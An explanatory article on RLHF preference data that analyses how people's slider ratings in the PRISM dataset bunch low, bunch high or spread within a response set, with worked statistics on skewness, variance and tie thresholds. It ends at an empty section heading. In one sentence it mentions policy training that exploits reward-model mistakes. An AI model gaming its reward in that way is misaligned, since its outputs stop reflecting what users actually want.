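# What skewed, narrow and wide rating distributions reveal about AI responses and preference data

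## How people rate AI responses and how models learn from the ratings

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting the next piece of text in a large body of documents. That makes them fluent, but it doesn't make them answer a question the way the person asking would like, so developers train them further on human judgments. People read several responses to the same request and record which one is best, or how good each one is. This further training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

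When one person rates four responses to the same prompt (the message a user sends to the model), the ratings can cluster near the bottom of the scale, cluster near the top, or lie far apart. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) mentions these cases in a footnote to its reasons for collecting ratings. Four terrible responses and four excellent ones are opposite experiences for the user, but the standard way of training on ratings barely distinguishes them, because it keeps the order of the ratings and discards where they lie on the scale.

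### One prompt from start to finish

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses a prompt from the PRISM data as its running example. A participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model from Google, answered "Jacob Zuma". OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, since office-holders change. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer.

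Before developers collect judgments like this one, they have usually trained the model to imitate responses that people wrote as demonstrations. Demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or creativity there is no single correct response to write. Comparing two responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one, so developers sample two or more responses to each prompt and ask people to judge them. A response set is the group of responses to one prompt that one person judges together.

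People cannot read everything a model produces during training, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. The reward model is normally a language model itself. Liu and colleagues describe how developers take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small layer that produces the score.

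In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (traditionally proximal policy optimization, PPO) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original version, because otherwise training tends to produce responses that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, though it relies on the same formula for how scores produce preferences.

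### What the person records

People can judge AI responses in several ways. One is to rate each response with its own number. The number may come from a Likert scale, which is a short row of steps such as 1 to 7, or from a visual analogue scale, which is a slider between two labelled ends whose position the software stores as a number. A rating records how good the person thinks a response is, and a set of ratings also records the order of the responses and the distances between them. However, rating takes more effort, and one person may give a 70 to a response that another gives an 85, even if they think it is equally good.

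In a simpler method, the person chooses between two responses, A and B, sometimes with "equal" as a third option. The resulting data shows only how the two responses rank against each other.

Graded preferences fall between simple rankings and absolute ratings. They record how strongly a rater prefers one response to another, but not how good either response is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic, which rules out ties because it has an even number of steps. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, uses "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in each direction. On any of these scales, "much better" can separate an excellent response from a mediocre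 one, or a poor response from a disastrous one.

Some evidence suggests that the grades carry information. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged 75 pairs a second time in a later session. They chose the same side again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first answered "much better" and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had answered "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could easily be chance. The researchers still thought the "slightly" judgments too inconsistent to use, and tested their models only on the "much" group.

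Direct comparisons were modestly more reliable than ratings in an experiment on the aesthetics of images reported in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026). Panels of five annotators either rated images one at a time or compared them in pairs, and the researchers converted the ratings into implied comparisons so they could measure agreement the same way for both. Fleiss' κ, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely, was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for implied ones. Neither figure is high, and judging images is a different task from judging chatbot answers. A project can also collect both formats. Annotators for *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave both 1–5 ratings and strong or weak preferences for responses to the same open-ended queries.

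### From preferences to scores

To train a reward model on comparisons, developers need a rule that links two scores to the chance of a preference. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic (sigmoid) function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give σ(0) = 0.5, and a large positive difference gives a probability near 1.

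The South African question can serve as an example, with invented scores. Early in training, the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 0.2 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is −0.3 and σ(−0.3) is about 0.43, so the model assigns a 43% probability to the participant's actual choice, the Ramaphosa answer. The training loss for this pair is −log σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A is the score of the preferred response and r_B is the score of the other, which comes to 0.85. Training changes the model's weights to reduce the loss. If the scores later become 1.1 and 0.1, the difference is 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. A reward model learns from many pairs in this way.

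Subtracting 5 from both scores gives −3.9 and −4.9. The difference is still 1, so the probability and the loss don't change, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two versions. A trained reward model will still give higher scores on some prompts than on others, but the comparisons did not determine those levels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends evaluating a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its effect on later training, and not treating its raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

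One might hope that the reinforcement learning stage brings the level back in. In theory it does not. Liu and colleagues give the best policy under the usual objective (expected score minus the penalty for drifting away) as

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ)

where π_ref(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose only two responses are possible, the starting model is equally likely to give either, and τ is 1. Scores of 1.1 and 0.1 then lead to a model that gives the better response 73% of the time. So do scores of −3.9 and −4.9. Anything that adds the same amount to every response to a prompt cancels out.

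Lambert points out that the "chosen" response in a preference dataset is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives shown. He adds that a model can still learn from well-labelled data in which every response was wrong. That seems right, because a less bad answer still points in a useful direction. But a developer can't tell from the label alone that every response was bad.

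### Turning ratings into pairs

Ratings record how good raters judged each response to be. Most projects that collect ratings then convert them into preference pairs, because training on comparisons is common practice. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, with the higher-rated one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Projects differ in which pairs they keep.

- OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, started from rankings and used every pair within them, as *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) recounts. Four responses give six pairs.
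- For UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings from GPT-4, the developers took the top-rated response and paired it with a random lower-rated one, according to Lambert. Four responses give one pair.
- For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), each scientist rated five research hypotheses. The researchers deliberately used only some of the possible pairs, to avoid overfitting, and left out ties.

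Suppose one person rates four responses to a prompt 92, 90, 80 and 80 out of 100, and four responses to another prompt 22, 20, 10 and 10. If every pair is used, each set yields five preference pairs and one tie. The labels are the same for both sets, even though the first set was rated near the top of the scale and the second near the bottom. The labels also omit the rating gap, which is the difference between the ratings of two responses in a set. A pair rated 92 and 90 gets the same kind of label as a pair rated 92 and 80.

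Researchers mostly discard ties. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, filter out "equal" pairs on the ground that a model cannot learn from them under the pairwise loss. The study of scientists dropped ties because doing so raised accuracy. That gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the accuracy test contained only pairs without ties and so could not measure whether a model recognises one. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* describes an older alternative, which treats a tie as an even split and averages the log-probabilities of the two possible preferences.

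Graded preferences also lose information before training. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work collected answers on an eight-point scale but reduced them to a binary label before training. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators grade each pair, kept the three grades that agreed best, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. They published the pairs that scored 0 but did not train reward models on them. They also removed any sample if even one annotator said that neither response was valid.

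Converting is a choice, and there is another option. Bansal and colleagues also trained a reward model by regression: they rescaled the 1–7 ratings to run from 0 to 1 and fitted the model to those numbers, so the level stayed in. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, ask when each approach works better. They write the true reward as f(x, a) + b(x), where x is the prompt and a the response. The term b depends on the prompt alone, and subtracting one response's reward from another's removes it:

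[f(x, a) + b(x)] − [f(x, a′) + b(x)] = f(x, a) − f(x, a′)

If b is a nuisance that the model cannot represent, subtracting it removes a source of error but can also make the estimates noisier. Lee and colleagues prove that, for linear models, neither method is always better. In the experiments they review, pairs helped in a study of mathematical reasoning, but neither approach was consistently better in early work on Atari games.

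A harsh rater would lower b for every response in a set, and so would a prompt that every model answers badly. Subtraction usefully removes the effect of the harsh rater, but it also removes the evidence that every model answered badly. Much of the difficulty in using ratings comes from having both effects combined in one number.

A converted rating may also not match the choice people would have made directly. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and direct choices for the same responses and found that the two disagreed in 58% of 500 human comparisons. That figure overstates the problem, because it counts a tie in the ratings and a preference in the direct choice as a disagreement, and because people's agreement with one another was limited too (62.7% on direct choices, with half credit when only one side said "equal"). The disagreements also fell mostly where the two responses seemed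 close in quality. Still, it is hard to treat the formats as interchangeable. Bansal and colleagues also used reward models trained on GPT-3.5's judgments to pick the best of several responses. When people judged the results by direct choice, the version trained on direct choices gained 11.2 points in win rate over the base model, and the version trained on ratings gained 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4 and 5 points, respectively.

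### The PRISM dataset

PRISM is well suited to studying rating patterns because it includes the original ratings, the set each rating came from and an identifier for the person who gave it. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork platform Prolific. The participants first filled in a survey about themselves and how they wanted AI to behave, then talked with language models about topics they chose. The conversation data contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models, but only 1,396 of the 1,500 participants appear in it.

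Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for six conversations: two on any topic, two on something that touched the participant's values, and two on something controversial in their community. The opening prompt went to four models picked at random from the 21. Some participants saw fewer than four responses because models that failed or took longer than 30 seconds were dropped. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. The researchers gave no guidelines about what makes a response good, and told participants to use their own judgment.

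The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, with ties broken at random. From the second turn on, participants rated two responses from that model. Opening turns therefore compare different models, while later turns compare two attempts by the model the participant already liked best, which makes the texts more alike by design. Later turns outnumber opening turns by more than two to one (8,011 of the 27,172 turns are openings), so an analysis that pools them will mostly describe later turns.

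Kirk and colleagues chose ratings partly because researchers can convert ratings into rankings but not the reverse, and partly to capture how strongly people preferred one response to another. They acknowledge that ratings are noisier and hard to compare between people, and write that in hindsight it might have been smarter to have participants rank the responses, or to collect both. Because the top-rated model stays in the conversation, participants also had an incentive to give high scores to models they wanted to keep talking to. Kirk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that some participants rated an offensive or erratic model highly just because it seemed more fun to talk to.

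The responses are short, averaging 89 words, though the researchers instructed the models to stay around 50. They also come from old models. Kirk and colleagues chose systems such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 in October 2023 and collected the data between 22 November and 22 December of that year. The ratings are good evidence of how people use a slider when they face several responses at once, but they don't show how good current models are or how often a current model's responses would all earn a low score.

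## Measuring the level, spread and skew of ratings

### The three cases in PRISM's footnote

Kirk and colleagues give three reasons for having participants rate every response on a slider. The third is that ratings allow "expression of preference intensity above and beyond chosen:rejected pairs". A footnote to that phrase gives three examples of what the responses in a set could be like:

- They could all be very poor and similar, which Kirk and colleagues label "negative skew, small spread".
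- They could all be very good and similar ("positive skew, small spread").
- They could be easy to tell apart ("no skew, wide spread").

The footnote gives these three cases as examples. It doesn't report how many of PRISM's response sets fit each case, how low a "very poor" rating is, or how close together "similar" ratings are. The first version of the paper, *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), used the same examples to explain why ratings are more expressive than chosen and rejected labels. Neither version gives evidence that real ratings fall into these three groups, or that any of the three is common.

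The examples also cover slightly more than the phrase they explain, "preference intensity", which means how much more a person likes one response than another. Preference intensity separates the third case, where the differences are large, from the other two, where they are small. It doesn't separate four terrible responses from four excellent ones, because the person has only a weak preference in both.

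We therefore need to measure both the level of a response set, which is where its ratings lie on the scale, and its spread, which is how far apart they lie. Ratings close together near the bottom of the scale are bunched low, and those close together near the top are bunched high.

### Mean, range, standard deviation and skewness

Suppose one person gives n ratings, x₁ to xₙ, to the responses in a set. The mean measures the level:

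x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The simplest measure of spread is the range, which is the highest rating minus the lowest. The standard deviation uses all the ratings. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean:

s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / n ]

Skewness measures asymmetry. The usual version, which Cox (2010), in *Speaking Stata*, sets out for users of statistical software, is the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation:

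g = [ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)³ / n ] / s³

Cubing keeps the sign of each distance and gives far more weight to large distances than to small ones. If most ratings lie a little below the mean and a few lie far above it, those few dominate the sum and g is positive. If most lie a little above the mean and a few lie far below it, g is negative.

For the ratings 6, 8, 10 and 12, the mean is 9 and the differences from it are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The squares of these differences add up to 20, so their average is 5 and the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. The cubes of the differences are −27, −1, 1 and 27, which add up to 0, so the skewness is 0. The same calculation for three more invented sets gives the following results.

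| Ratings | Pattern | Mean | Range | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 8, 10, 12 | bunched low | 9 | 6 | 2.24 | 0 |
| 88, 90, 92, 94 | bunched high | 91 | 6 | 2.24 | 0 |
| 10, 35, 65, 90 | spread out | 50 | 80 | 30.2 | 0 |
| 8, 10, 12, 90 | three low, one high | 30 | 82 | 34.7 | 1.15 |

The first three rows are the three cases in the footnote, and all have zero skewness. The first and second rows have different means, and the third differs from both on either measure of spread. Only the fourth row is skewed, and it fits none of the footnote's cases.

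Different software may give different values for these numbers because it uses different formulas. Many programs divide by n − 1 instead of n when computing a standard deviation, which turns 2.24 into 2.58. Some also adjust skewness for small samples by multiplying it by √[n(n − 1)] / (n − 2). For four ratings that factor is 1.73, so the 1.15 in the last row becomes 1.99. These differences are small in a large pool of ratings.

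### Two opposite uses of "positive skew"

In statistics, "positive skew" means that the long tail points towards high values. Kirk and colleagues instead use it for ratings that lie towards the high end. They describe participants' scores for particular qualities of the model they had chosen, such as how well it wrote, as "more positively skewed (bunched to 100)". In an appendix, they describe participants' opening ratings as having a "slight positive skew relative to the mid-point of the scale". Their "skew" therefore refers to whether ratings are above the middle of the scale (positive) or below it (negative).

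Statisticians have also used "skewness" loosely. Cox notes that competent authors use it for different formulas, and that Karl Pearson, who introduced the term, used it for the mean minus the mode (the most common value), divided by the standard deviation. PRISM's wording doesn't fit Pearson's formula either, because when most ratings are near 100 and a few are much lower, the low ratings pull the mean below the mode and make the result negative.

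One of PRISM's own results shows the conflict in numbers. Before the conversations, participants rated how important they thought it was for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, on a scale from 0 to 100. Kirk and colleagues call the result a "highly-skewed positive distribution", with means between 86 and 89 and standard deviations between 14 and 16. Ratings with those values can hardly have positive skewness. Meer and Weeks (2023), in *Bounded distributions place limits on skewness and larger moments*, prove that if no value can exceed a maximum M, then

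g ≤ (M − x̄)/s − s/(M − x̄)

With a standard deviation of 14, this gives 14/14 − 14/14 = 0 for a mean of 86 and 11/14 − 14/11, or about −0.49, for a mean of 89. Every combination within the reported values gives zero or less, though rounding in those values might allow a result slightly above zero.

If the mean is 86, no rating can be more than 14 points above it. A standard deviation of 14 then requires either some ratings well below the mean or every rating exactly 14 points away from it, half at 100 and half at 72. Real slider ratings take many values, so their skewness is lower than the limit. The medians are 92 for fluency and 97 for factuality and helpfulness, well above the means, which also suggests negative skew.

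In a large collection of ratings, PRISM's sign for skew is usually the opposite of the statistical one, but in a single set it may not be. The ratings 88, 90, 92 and 94 have "positive skew" in PRISM's sense but zero skewness by the formula. The signs are opposite for the ratings 8, 10, 12 and 90. Their mean of 30 is below the middle of the scale, so PRISM's wording would make their skew negative, while the formula gives 1.15. It is safest to write "bunched low" and "bunched high" and to use "skewness" only for the number the formula gives.

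### Why skewness doesn't describe a single set

Swapping the signs wouldn't rescue the footnote's labels, because skewness doesn't depend on level or spread. Adding 82 to each of the ratings 6, 8, 10 and 12 gives 88, 90, 92 and 94, and every distance from the mean stays the same. Multiplying all the distances by ten multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by a thousand, so the skewness doesn't change. Meer and Weeks describe this property as useful, and it is for comparing the shapes of distributions measured in different units. It doesn't help here, because the footnote's cases differ in level and spread.

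Skewness doesn't measure how far apart the ratings are. The ratings 8, 8, 8 and 9 have a skewness of 1.155, and so do 8, 8, 8 and 90. In the first set, the top response leads by one point on a 100-point slider, which could be a slight movement of the hand. In the second, it leads by 82. If all four ratings are equal, skewness is undefined because its formula divides by the standard deviation, which is zero.

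Skewness is even less suited to sets of two ratings. The mean of two different ratings lies halfway between them, so their deviations from it are d and −d. The cubes of these deviations cancel, so the skewness is zero whether the ratings are 1 and 100 or 90 and 91. Every PRISM turn after the first, or about 71% of all turns, has only two ratings.

Larger sets allow some skewness, but not much. For n ratings, its size cannot exceed

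(n − 2) / √(n − 1)

Cox traces the limit to a proof by Wilkins in 1944 and an independent one by Kirby in 1974, and *Skewness-Kurtosis* (2025) gives the same formula. The limit is 0 for two ratings, 0.71 for three, 1.155 for four and 1.5 for five. A set reaches it when all its ratings but one are equal. (Cox's printed table has 1.399 for four values, because the code that produced it subtracts 1/(n − 1) where the formula requires 1/√(n − 1). His own simulation agrees with the formula: the highest skewness in 10,000 samples of 50 values was 6.857, which is 48/7.)

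A skewness of 1.15 is nearly the maximum for four ratings, though it might seem moderate to a reader used to large samples. It means that one response was rated well above the other three, which had similar ratings. The third and fourth sets in the table have almost the same range, but quality rises in steps in the third, while the fourth has one good response and three bad ones. The fourth set's mean of 30 is not close to any rating the person gave.

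Level and spread don't fully describe a set of ratings. The gap between the best and second-best ratings captures what they miss better than skewness does, because it is measured in points on the scale. The gap is 25 points in the third set and 78 in the fourth. With only four ratings, one can also list them in order.

### Choosing a measure of spread

The range is easy to explain, and for two ratings it is the rating gap. Its weakness is that it tends to grow with the number of ratings, since each extra rating is another chance of an extreme value. If ratings were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the range would average about 1.13 times the distribution's standard deviation for two ratings and about 2.06 times for four.

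In the PRISM paper, Kirk and colleagues plot the mean and range of the ratings in each turn, averaged across conversations. After the opening turn, the mean rose and the range fell. They attribute this to the switch to similar responses from the preferred model. That is a sensible explanation, but part of the fall in range would have happened anyway, because participants went from rating up to four responses to rating two, and the range tends to be smaller with fewer ratings.

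The standard deviation only partly solves this. Dividing by n makes small sets look narrower than they should, and dividing by n − 1 removes most, but not all, of that bias. A simple alternative is the average gap between all pairs of ratings in a set. Under the same assumption of independent draws, its expected value is the same for two ratings as for four. It is 3.3 for the ratings 6, 8, 10 and 12, and 45 for 10, 35, 65 and 90. Comparing only sets of the same size also works, which for PRISM means separating full opening sets from incomplete ones. If every later turn had exactly two ratings, the dataset's 68,371 ratings imply an average of about 3.75 per opening turn, so a fair number of opening sets must have fewer than four.

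The level of a set of ratings also limits its spread. If four ratings on a scale from 1 to 100 have a mean of 91, they add up to 364, so the widest possible set is 64, 100, 100 and 100, with a range of 36. A range of 80 is possible only if the mean lies between 21 and 80. Very high and very low sets therefore tend to be narrow partly because of arithmetic, and their narrowness alone isn't evidence that people stop noticing differences between responses near the ends of the scale.

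### Pooled ratings and single sets

Published datasets often come with a histogram of all their ratings. The histogram doesn't show which ratings came from the same set, so readers can't use it to find the footnote's cases.

Suppose a project collects 100 response sets. In 50 of them the ratings are 6, 8, 10 and 12, and in the other 50 they are 88, 90, 92 and 94. The 400 pooled ratings have a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 41 and a skewness of 0. The pool therefore fits the description "no skew, wide spread", which the footnote uses for responses that are easy to tell apart, yet no two responses to the same prompt differ by more than 6 points. If all 100 sets had been 10, 35, 65 and 90, the ratings within each set would have been more spread out, but the pool would have had the same mean and skewness and a smaller standard deviation, 30.

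The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, shows where the width comes from. When all sets have the same number of ratings,

variance of the pool = average variance within sets + variance of the set means

For the project with the narrow sets, the average variance within sets is 5, and the variance of the set means (half of them 9 and half of them 91) is 41², or 1,681. Differences within sets therefore account for 0.3% of the total variance of 1,686. For the project with the wide sets, all the means are 50, so differences within sets account for all of the variance. Only the variance within sets affects how far apart the two responses in a preference pair are. When sets differ in size, the formula still holds if each set is weighted by its number of ratings.

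Because neither term can be negative, the pool's spread can overstate the average spread within sets but can't understate it. If the pool is narrow, the sets are narrow on average too, but a wide pool can contain sets of almost any width.

Skewness has the same problem. If 75 of the 100 sets are bunched high and 25 are bunched low, the pooled ratings have a skewness of −1.15. If the proportions are reversed, it is +1.15. In both cases, each set has a skewness of zero. The pooled figure reflects how many sets were high and how many were low, and doesn't show whether people could tell the responses within a set apart.

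Skewness is still a reasonable way to describe a pool of ratings. An auditor might use it to check whether one part of a dataset has a longer low tail than another. The pool should be large, because small samples tend to understate strong skewness. In one of Cox's simulations, samples of 50 from a distribution with a skewness of 6.18 had an average skewness of only 2.62. That distribution had no upper limit, but slider ratings do, so the bias should usually be milder for ratings. A histogram should accompany the number, since zero skewness can come from one hump in the middle of the scale or from two humps at the ends.

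PRISM's appendix contains both kinds of summary. The plot by turn is based on each set's own mean and range, so it describes ratings within sets, although an average range of 30 could come from sets that all have a range near 30 or from a mixture of very narrow and very wide ones. Another plot shows each participant's mean score and the range of the scale they used. Most participants used more than 50 points of the scale in opening turns. If that range covers all of a participant's opening ratings, as the term "scale usage" suggests, it is a pooled figure. Someone who rated everything about one topic near 20 and everything about another near 90 would have a range of about 70, even if they rated all responses to the same prompt about the same.

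Finding the footnote's cases in real data requires grouping the ratings by set before calculating anything. In PRISM, the 68,371 ratings form 27,172 sets, each with its own mean, spread and number of ratings. Plotting each set as a point, with level on one axis and spread on the other, separates the sets whose ratings are bunched low, bunched high or spread widely. The plot also shows sets with ratings bunched in the middle, which the footnote doesn't mention.

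Counting the sets in each group also requires cut-offs, which the footnote doesn't give. The closest thing in the paper is the 5-point tie threshold that Kirk and colleagues used when ranking the models. The ratings 6, 8, 10 and 12 have a range of 6, so they count as bunched if the maximum range is 10 but not if it is 5. Any count of bunched sets should therefore state its cut-offs and show how the count changes under different ones.

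## How often ratings are narrow, and how narrow they are

Kirk and colleagues' plots of the PRISM ratings and a later reanalysis show roughly how much ratings vary within a set of responses. Participants usually rated the responses in an opening turn far apart, and rated those in later turns higher and closer together.

### Opening turns

Kirk and colleagues describe each participant's slider use with two measures. Centrality is where the ratings lie (a value near 50 is the middle of the slider), and expressivity is how much of the slider they cover. These correspond to level and spread, but for a person instead of a response set. In opening turns, most participants had a centrality of about 50 or slightly more and an expressivity above 50. In later turns, their ratings lay well above the middle and covered a narrow range.

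Expressivity seems to pool a participant's ratings across prompts, so it can't show how widely ratings vary within a single set of responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a reanalysis from October 2026, mainly examines whether the priorities people state in a survey match what they reward when they rate responses. To do this, Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared ratings within each opening turn, using 29,347 responses from 7,978 conversations. The median gap between the highest and lowest ratings in a set was 52 points.

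Chen and colleagues left out 670 responses of fewer than three words, most of them one-word outputs from a single model. Adding a rating to a set can widen its range but can't shrink it, so the median range for the full data is probably a little higher.

When four ratings have a range of 52, the average gap between pairs is between 26 and 35 points, depending on where the two middle ratings lie. This is because the six gaps add up to three times the range plus the gap between the middle ratings. A developer who uses every pair will train on gaps of about that size, and would have to pair only the best response with the worst to get the full 52.

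Another result from Kirk and colleagues suggests that most opening sets were not bunched. For each pair of models, they correlated the ratings the two received in conversations where both had answered the same prompt. If most sets had been bunched low or high, a high rating for one response would usually have come with high ratings for the others, and the correlations would have been strong. They were generally weak, though Kirk and colleagues caution that the data for this comparison is sparse. The exceptions were models from the same family, such as OpenAI's GPT models, or Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. Sets with several models from one family are therefore more likely to be bunched.

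PRISM's models differed greatly in ability, so projects that compare similar models will probably see sets narrower than the 52-point figure. Data from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) could test this. In that study, 530 of the original participants returned two years later and talked to four versions of Meta's Llama models that had been trained or prompted differently. They rated each conversation on a slider with the same end labels as PRISM's. If they gave narrower ranges to these related models than to the mixed ones in 2023, that would support the explanation that differences between the models widened PRISM's ranges. The test would be imperfect, because they rated whole conversations instead of single responses.

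### Later turns

In the later turns, both responses come from the model that the participant rated highest in the opening turn, so these turns come close to the footnote's case of responses that are all very good and similar.

The average range per turn falls partly because later sets are smaller, but this probably doesn't explain why expressivity is also lower in later turns. Expressivity seems to cover all of a participant's ratings of each kind, and participants gave more ratings in later turns (about 27 on average) than in opening turns (about 22). A person's overall range is at least as wide as the range of any one of their sets, so if the overall range is narrow, every set was narrow too.

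The higher level is harder to interpret, because the participant's own ratings decided which model continued. Suppose someone rates the opening responses 80, 60, 50 and 30. The mean is 55 and the range is 50. The first model continues, and its next two responses get 80 and 78. The mean has risen to 79 and the range has fallen to 2, although the model's responses have not improved. It is fairer to compare the later ratings with the 80 than with the 55, but even then they will probably be slightly lower, because the highest of four ratings is often partly luck. The participant may have moved the slider a bit too far, or the model may have written an unusually good response.

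A response can win the opening turn without being good. If the opening ratings are 20, 15, 10 and 5, the model rated 20 continues, and its next two responses may get 20 and 18. These ratings are close together but low, and an average over all later turns would hide that. An analyst who wants examples of the "very good and similar" case should therefore select later turns by their ratings.

The quality of the responses could also change in the second turn because the participant might ask an easy follow-up question, or press the model on something it had refused to discuss. Kirk and colleagues required at least two turns and encouraged participants to vary the length, and the number of conversations drops sharply after the second turn. Later turns therefore come only from conversations that participants chose to extend, perhaps because they were enjoying them. Comparing the first turn with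 the second avoids this selection effect, because every conversation has both.

The researchers' choice of settings partly determined how similar the two responses were. A language model picks each piece of text at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. Kirk and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.0 for models whose default would have made the two responses too alike. The Claude models could choose only among the five most likely candidates at each step, while the GPT models had no such limit. Participants who continued with Claude therefore probably saw more similar pairs than those who continued with GPT-4, so differences in later-turn ranges between models would partly reflect these settings.

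### The smallest gap that counts

If one response gets 71 and another gets 70, few people would say the rater preferred the first. Kirk and colleagues recommend a tie threshold of 5 to 10 points, so one response beats another only if its rating is higher by more than the threshold.

In 44 cases, two or more models happened to give exactly the same response to a prompt, so a participant rated the same text more than once in one turn. Any difference between those ratings is noise. One participant typed "hello", received the same greeting from three models and rated it 97, 93 and 97. The median difference across the 44 cases was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. In three quarters of the cases the difference was 6.25 points or less, so a few large differences must have raised the mean.

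This is weak support for a precise threshold. At a threshold of 5, at least a quarter of the 44 cases would still have a "winner" among identical texts, but a quarter is only 11 cases. The noise is probably larger in ordinary sets, because participants who saw identical responses together on the screen could notice the repetition and match the sliders. They would have no such cue with two different responses of equal quality. Kirk and colleagues call the choice of threshold "quite arbitrary" and leave it to the people using the data. When they varied it, the models at the top and bottom of their ranking stayed in place, but the order in the middle changed.

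The threshold has a larger effect on preference pairs. The ratings 92, 90, 80 and 80 give five pairs if any difference counts. With a threshold of 5, the pair rated 92 and 90 becomes a tie and four pairs remain. With a threshold of 10, the two pairs rated 90 and 80 also become ties, and only two pairs remain. These results can look inconsistent, because the response rated 92 ties with the one rated 90, which ties with those rated 80, yet the response rated 92 is still preferred to both of those. A developer who needs a complete ranking therefore can't simply merge tied responses into groups.

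The number of ties also limits how many opening sets can be bunched. With a threshold of 5, 20% of PRISM's 42,306 opening pairs are ties. Four ratings that all lie within 5 points of each other produce six ties, so if every tie came from such a set, there would be about 1,400 of these sets. The numbers of turns, ratings and pairs imply that roughly 6,200 opening sets have all four responses, so at most 23% of them can be bunched this tightly. The true share must be lower because wide sets also contain ties, such as 92 and 90 in a set rated 92, 90, 40 and 15. The limit covers sets bunched anywhere on the scale and doesn't show how many were low or high.

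Kirk and colleagues compare their 20% with Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors see responses from two anonymous models and vote for one or for a tie. Visitors voted for a tie in 31% of comparisons. People may call two responses equal even when they would rate them more than 5 points apart, in which case the 5-point cutoff is too low. But the visitors, prompts and models all differed from PRISM's, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

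### Gaps when people name a winner

A threshold based on duplicates measures how consistently people use a slider, but not how far apart two ratings are when the rater would say that one response is better. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) collected ratings and direct comparisons from the same people. They took 100 prompts from PRISM's unguided conversations, with two responses to each, and recruited new participants in the United States. About half read the responses, and the rest heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. Each participant rated both responses in 20 pairs on a slider like PRISM's, and also chose a winner or declared a tie for each pair.

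When participants declared a tie, their ratings differed by an average of 3.3 points for text and 3.9 for audio. When they named a winner, the average gap was 41.7 points for text and 27.9 for audio, with medians of 34 and 20.

The tie figures fit PRISM's 5-point threshold well, since a typical declared tie would also count as a tie under it. However, the two judgments aren't independent, because participants gave the ratings first. Someone who has just put two sliders in nearly the same place may feel that a tie is the consistent answer.

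The average rating gap when people name a winner can be much larger than the smallest gap at which they would name one, although Broukhim and colleagues discuss the average as a "decision threshold". Someone who names a winner whenever the gap exceeds 5 points could have an average gap of 40 if the responses in most pairs differ greatly in quality. The average also depends on the choice of pairs. Broukhim and colleagues took a quarter of their pairs from the 10% with the largest differences in length (at least 449 characters), and participants tended to rate longer responses higher. A random sample of pairs might have produced smaller gaps.

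A developer who required a gap of at least 41.7 would throw away most of the real preferences. Even a cut-off of 20 would discard about half of the audio pairs for which participants named a winner. The results are compatible with a threshold between 5 and 10, but they don't show that it perfectly separates indifference from preference.

The difference between text and audio shows that the same gap can mean different things even on the same slider. The words were identical and Broukhim and colleagues assigned participants to text or audio at random, so the content can't explain the difference. Listeners may have needed less of a difference to name a winner, or they may have felt equally strong preferences but placed their ratings closer together. The averages fit both explanations. A 25-point gap is fairly ordinary for an audio winner but small for a text winner, so a project that pools the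 two should not apply one threshold to both.

### How strong preferences are in the HelpSteer datasets

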